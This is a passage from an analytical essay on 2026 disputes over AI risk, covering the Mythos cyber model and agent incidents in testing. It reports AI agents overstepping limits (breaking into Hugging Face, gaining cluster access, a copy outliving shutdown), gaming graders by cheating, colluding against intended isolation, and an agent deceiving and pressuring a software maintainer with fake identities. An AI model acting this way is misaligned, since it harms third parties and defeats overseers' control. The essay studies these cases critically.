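Kapoor responds to the alarm over Mythos by comparing Mythos to fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. Fuzzers also caused alarm, because attackers could use them to find flaws, but they ended up helping defenders, and programmers now run them routinely.

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic make the same comparison. They expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but worry that attackers might gain before then if companies release such models carelessly. They therefore disagree with Kapoor less about the long-run outcome than about how difficult the transition will be.

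The comparison with fuzzers is weakest on exploits. A fuzzer finds an input that crashes a program, but a skilled person must still work out how to turn the crash into an attack. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for an attack and had a working one by morning. Defenders can use the same model, but they have to fix a flaw and get everyone to install the fix, while an attacker needs only one machine without it.

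### Does frightening people pay?

The advertising charge is plausible for Mythos, because announcing a model too dangerous to sell is excellent publicity and giving it away to large companies is a good way to win customers. The charge that Anthropic used fear to seek rules against its rivals fits events less well, because the government restricted Anthropic's own product. Axios reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration shut down access to the successor, Mythos 5, before letting Anthropic offer it again to a limited group of government-approved organizations. The administration also asked OpenAI to restrict its newest model. It is unclear how much Anthropic's own warnings contributed.

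Later in the year, companies themselves held back models. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

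A company earns nothing from a model it doesn't release, and pure marketing would not normally require it to stop selling. A skeptic can answer that the companies gave up little. OpenAI had a newer model out in November, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. That estimate is a good reason to doubt that the delay makes anyone much safer, but a weaker reason to doubt Amodei's sincerity, since six weeks is a long time for a company racing its competitors.

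LeCun now rejects the marketing theory, at least some of the time. In an October 2026 interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he said that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and called Amodei "completely deluded". This conflicts with Sacks's account, in which Amodei is pursuing a sophisticated strategy and so must know what he is doing (a bootlegger, in Andreessen's terms), because a deluded man believes his own warnings (a Baptist).

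LeCun has not been consistent about why AI executives give warnings. While still at Meta, he said Amodei was either "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or suffering from a superiority complex, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2026 he told people not to listen to chief executives who predict mass job losses, because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". The statements can be partly reconciled, because a claim that terrifies the public may also impress corporate buyers, and people easily believe what they profit from. But if Amodei is sincere, skeptics can't rely on his motives and have to show that his beliefs are false.

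### The critics have interests too

Andreessen says that anyone who takes a salary to spread panic about AI is probably a bootlegger. The same rule would apply to anyone who profits from reassuring people about AI. Andreessen's firm, a16z, invests in AI startups that regulation might burden, and it repeats his bootlegger argument on its website while explaining why it built its own political program. LeCun's AMI Labs, a rival to the makers of language models, has raised €1 billion and favors open source, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

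None of this makes the critics wrong either, but statements that serve the speaker's interests deserve little weight. Anthropic would probably call its model formidable whether or not it was, and Aisle would probably say that cheaper models could compete. Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight, such as Fort's admission about the repaired code. LeCun deserves some credit for the same reason. When the government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's models, he called the ban medieval and compared it to banning the printing press, even though it hurt a company he competes with and dislikes.

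### What attackers did with AI in 2026

On November 24, 2026, the UK government's cyber defense agency, the National Cyber Security Centre, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they were not a new kind of attack, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those the agency had seen.

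This fits the warning from Carlini and colleagues about a difficult transition better than the idea that the whole alarm was for show. It also supports Kapoor, since ordinary defenses still work when people use them. It supports LeCun only in part. Some attackers used cheap open models, so Anthropic was not simply inventing a danger from openness, but others used illicitly resold access to models, which suggests that keeping models closed does not keep criminals out.

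In these attacks, a person picks the target and the AI does what that person wants, so they are evidence about misuse rather than misalignment. A company that was right about hackers has earned some trust in its judgment of what its models can do, but the hackers' success is almost no evidence about whether those models would attack anyone on their own.

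## Were the AI agent break-ins of 2026 engineering failures or signs of lost control?

In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why they did not expect AI systems acting on their own to cause a disaster. They treated AI as a powerful tool, like electricity or the internet, that people can and should keep under control. They accepted that leading models had already shown some deception, but called it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one".

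### Why they expect people to stay in control

Their case rests on four expectations about how organizations use technology:

1. Organizations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable at less important ones.
2. Developers will shut down and redesign a system that misbehaves along the way.
3. People will stay in charge of even very advanced AI, through audits, monitoring and limits on what each system can reach.
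4. Downstream defenses will limit the harm when a system does misbehave. These are protections at the places where an AI's output would do damage, such as access controls and email filters, and not inside the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. They say this would lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign", long before anyone gave such a machine real power.

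They class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was always going to either hit or miss, and better measurements settled which. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is mostly about how events will unfold, so more observation would not remove much of it. Calling misalignment speculative therefore commits them to taking new observations seriously and does not mean they think the risk is imaginary.

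In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, against "extraordinary" government intervention. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers may justify stopping companies from selling some products. By their account, an intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that has not happened yet, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. They add that controls on nuclear weapons worked partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, but that AI has no such bottleneck and rivals can catch up within months. They would rather strengthen society's defenses.

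Both pieces came out before the break-ins, so comparing them with what happened tests the argument but does not show what the two men think now.

### The incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents were communicating with each other, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

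The same month, the UK AI Security Institute caught agents acting against real people and organizations during its own tests (*Incident Report*, 2026). In October, Anthropic disclosed less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had worked around restrictions or submitted a form it should not have, in some cases on US government websites.

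In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot" and says agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, uses the same term in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Speaking for herself, she fears the break-in may be the last such warning.

### LeCun: the sandboxes leaked

In an interview published on October 1, LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed".

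He has a strong case about OpenAI's sandboxes. The Stack quotes Jason Keirstead, a security executive, who wondered how the company's sandbox procedure worked and who had designed it. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had been warned beforehand that its training approach could lead to this kind of hacking incident.

The explanation does not fit the British case. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and it says no agent escaped its sandbox. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and although internet access let it reach the maintainer, that access does not explain the deception.

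The claim that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" is partly true of their goal but false of the means they used. OpenAI had asked its agents to attack practice software. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks. Written reasoning may not show what drives a model, but here it shows that the models could state the limit before they crossed it.

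The attack did not even serve the goal. According to OpenAI, it did not improve the agents' scores, and most of them already had the answers they needed from cheating. They kept going because they wrongly concluded that the grading program would also check how they got the answers. Some abandoned their own tasks and gathered access that might be useful to the group.

Anthropic also attributed its own summer incidents to more than sandboxing failures. Some of its models reached real systems during security tests because a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). LeCun describes this kind of mistake, and he could add that the models stayed focused on their assigned tests and did not pursue goals of their own. But Anthropic also blamed "motivated reasoning, and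 willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task", as quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

LeCun finds it reassuring that the agents were pursuing an assigned goal, but the same fact worries Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), Hinton says that today's systems mainly try to achieve whatever goals people give them, and that a system could derive harmful subgoals without any bad actor. The July incident was a small example of this, since nobody had assigned the subgoal of breaking into another company. It is not evidence that a stronger system's subgoals would include getting rid of people, which LeCun considers science fiction.

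The break-ins could have been "totally preventable" and still be warnings, because most warnings are about preventable things. When a preventable fault brings down a jet, to borrow LeCun's comparison from Seoul, investigators treat the crash as a warning about every other aircraft with the same fault. The AI equivalent would be to ask which other companies have insecure sandboxes and similarly trained models. By August, three organizations had reported related problems.

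### Shutdown came nine weeks later

The incident is a harder test for Narayanan and Kapoor, because they made predictions about what developers would do. The dates come from Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, who worked from OpenAI's disclosures:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission, and nobody stops the work |
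| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff advise that the test can continue |
| July 5–7 | OpenAI finds a serious compromise of an internal system, makes partial repairs and resumes testing |
| July 10–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 20 | OpenAI confirms that its own models were responsible |
| July 23 | OpenAI shuts down the research models |
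| July 29 | OpenAI finds one last copy still running |

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

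Narayanan and Kapoor have a good defense, since this happened in testing and not deployment. They predicted that a system would have to prove itself before anyone gave it important work. The model behind most of the attack was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and it failed the test about as badly as a model can. OpenAI then locked away the model, delayed some of its training runs and set stricter alignment requirements. Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies slowed some releases or training, though neither stopped. On this view, the process of earning trust worked, but it was slow and others were harmed along the way.

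But this defense weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the risks of AI come mainly from deploying it and not from developing it, because here the harm came from development. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Testing is a poor way to protect the public from dangerous AI systems if those systems can get out of the test environment.

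The delay occurred, according to OpenAI, because the leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know about the agents' communications, part of which another team had seen in May. Such a lapse could happen in any industry, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call it a normal company failure. But their argument depends on companies noticing misbehavior and acting on it promptly, and OpenAI resumed the tests even though it had the evidence, the staff and a working alarm.

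Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that agents trained by rewarding a single measured objective would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the real world. They warned that this common training method is notorious for producing unintended behavior, and gave the example of a game-playing program that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to circle one spot and collect points forever.

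OpenAI uses the same boat race to explain what went wrong in July. It found that a training run behind its research model had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that the cheating had grown more elaborate as training went on. The test made the problem worse by including 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The prediction was therefore half right, because the agents were ineffective (the attack gained them nothing) but still dangerous.

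Downstream defenses did better, though unevenly. Hugging Face's defenses did not keep the agents out, but the company disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew it was responsible. In the British case, a human maintainer refused the malicious code, and AISI ended all its test runs within about an hour of the alert. These outcomes support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary precautions matter more than a perfectly behaved model. But AISI cautions that several cases were close calls that depended on people being vigilant, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

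Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about government holds up well, but it now rules out fewer policies. By their criteria, rules on how companies contain their own tests would not be very extraordinary, because the harm has already happened and the company that would bear the burden caused it. A ban on releasing powerful models would still be highly extraordinary. The incident counts against their earlier preference for regulating how people use AI more than how companies develop it. Constantin notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the break-in.

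### Whose fault is a "rogue" agent?

Forlini quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling the Hugging Face break-in the "responsibility of OpenAI management". Nguyen and colleagues agree, and they want regulators to enforce that responsibility. They object to the word "rogue" because it makes a company's decisions look like the independent choices of a machine. They want investigators to start from what managers knew and did, and they warn that starting from the model's behavior could build OpenAI's defense for it. Their argument has practical relevance because a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries.

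Like LeCun, Nguyen and colleagues blame bad design, but they argue that someone should be held accountable for it, while LeCun uses the same diagnosis to argue that there is little to fear.

Nguyen and colleagues are right that OpenAI has an interest in describing its AI as uncontrollable, because a company under investigation benefits from saying that no human directed the break-ins. That is a reason to discount OpenAI's talk of a warning shot somewhat, but not its admission that its own training had rewarded cheating, which is much less convenient for the company. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. Nguyen and colleagues would presumably answer that alignment is the company's job too.

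They go too far in saying that there is no evidence the agents "could not be controlled". OpenAI was able to switch the agents off, and eventually did, but for weeks it had lost control in the sense of knowing what they were doing and keeping them within their task. Negligence by OpenAI would not show that the agents were harmless, just as a mine owner's negligence does not show that methane is harmless. An inquiry into a mine explosion has to examine both the owner's conduct and the danger of the gas to learn how to prevent another.

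In late August Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had criticized Andreessen's essay, published a widely read account of the incident. It described "civilizations" of agents that rose, fell and sacrificed their members. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the account dangerously misleading because of its humanlike language. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprints Seth's reply and endorses it. Seth argues that agents do not feel time passing and cannot die because they were never alive. He fears that such language distracts from the lax testing that let the attack happen and encourages people to demand rights for software.

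Both men take the incident seriously. Seth writes in the same reply that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things" and that testing and sandboxing must improve massively. Glyn Moody takes a similar position in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), rejecting the word "rogue" but describing with some alarm how OpenAI's agents impersonated the administrator of a German-language wiki.

Seth's correction is sound, but little of the case for worry depends on whether the agents were excited, and it makes no difference to Hugging Face. His comparison is less helpful. He says agents do what their code tells them, "just as water finds its way down a slope", but these agents were much harder to predict than water. Nobody wrote code that told them to attack Hugging Face. The behavior came out of training, and OpenAI needed weeks of investigation to work out how.

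### Is this the behavior "in the wild" that Sacks had not seen?

Taken literally, Sacks's claim was about blackmail, and the summer's incidents don't contradict it, since none of the published accounts describes blackmail. The British case comes closest, because an agent there used false identities to pressure a real person, but it had no secret to threaten him with.

His broader complaint, that researchers had scripted the bad behavior, is harder to maintain. No one at OpenAI revised a prompt hundreds of times to make agents attack Hugging Face, and AISI says it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

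Critics of the blackmail tests complained that the researchers had closed off every harmless way to succeed, and the new cases share a similar problem. OpenAI gave agents tasks that may have had no solution, and a faulty prompt in some of AISI's runs implied that the challenge could not be solved within the rules. Two careful organizations did this by accident, so impossible assignments are evidently not just an artificial device. AISI adds that the faulty prompt does not explain everything, since an agent sometimes broke the rules even when it had the instructions it needed to succeed.

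The break-ins can be called "in the wild" because the victims were real, but the agents were under test, often with some of their normal safeguards off. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic's October cases make that finding slightly less reassuring because they include internal use of Claude as well as evaluations, although their impact was minimal.

Andreessen joked in 2023 about AI systems seizing their computers, and in July 2026 agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Because he made the joke three years before the incident, it doesn't show what he thinks of the incident.

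In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in *The Nation*, David Futrelle (2026) argues that the summer's incidents have made denying AI risk untenable. He compares them to cockroaches, because someone who sees one can assume there are more. Reports from Anthropic and Meta followed the Hugging Face disclosure, then came the German wiki incident and an attack on a major library of shared code. Security researchers listed more than two dozen other sites. Futrelle concludes that people should be afraid and that governments should regulate aggressively.

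The comparison works well for undisclosed incidents, and there are probably more of them, since OpenAI acknowledged the wiki and the code library only after outsiders had found them. It is less useful for counting evidence, because many of the cases involve the same company's agents and several arose in similar tests. The two dozen affected sites therefore amount to far fewer than two dozen independent signs of danger.

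Futrelle also cites insiders' beliefs, including an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. That researcher may be right, but the estimate is a judgment about future systems rather than a measurement from the Hugging Face incident. The break-ins show that AI agents do not always act within their instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed otherwise, and they could accept nearly every fact in Futrelle's article and still ask how a failure that OpenAI ended by switching off some computers would become one that nobody can stop.
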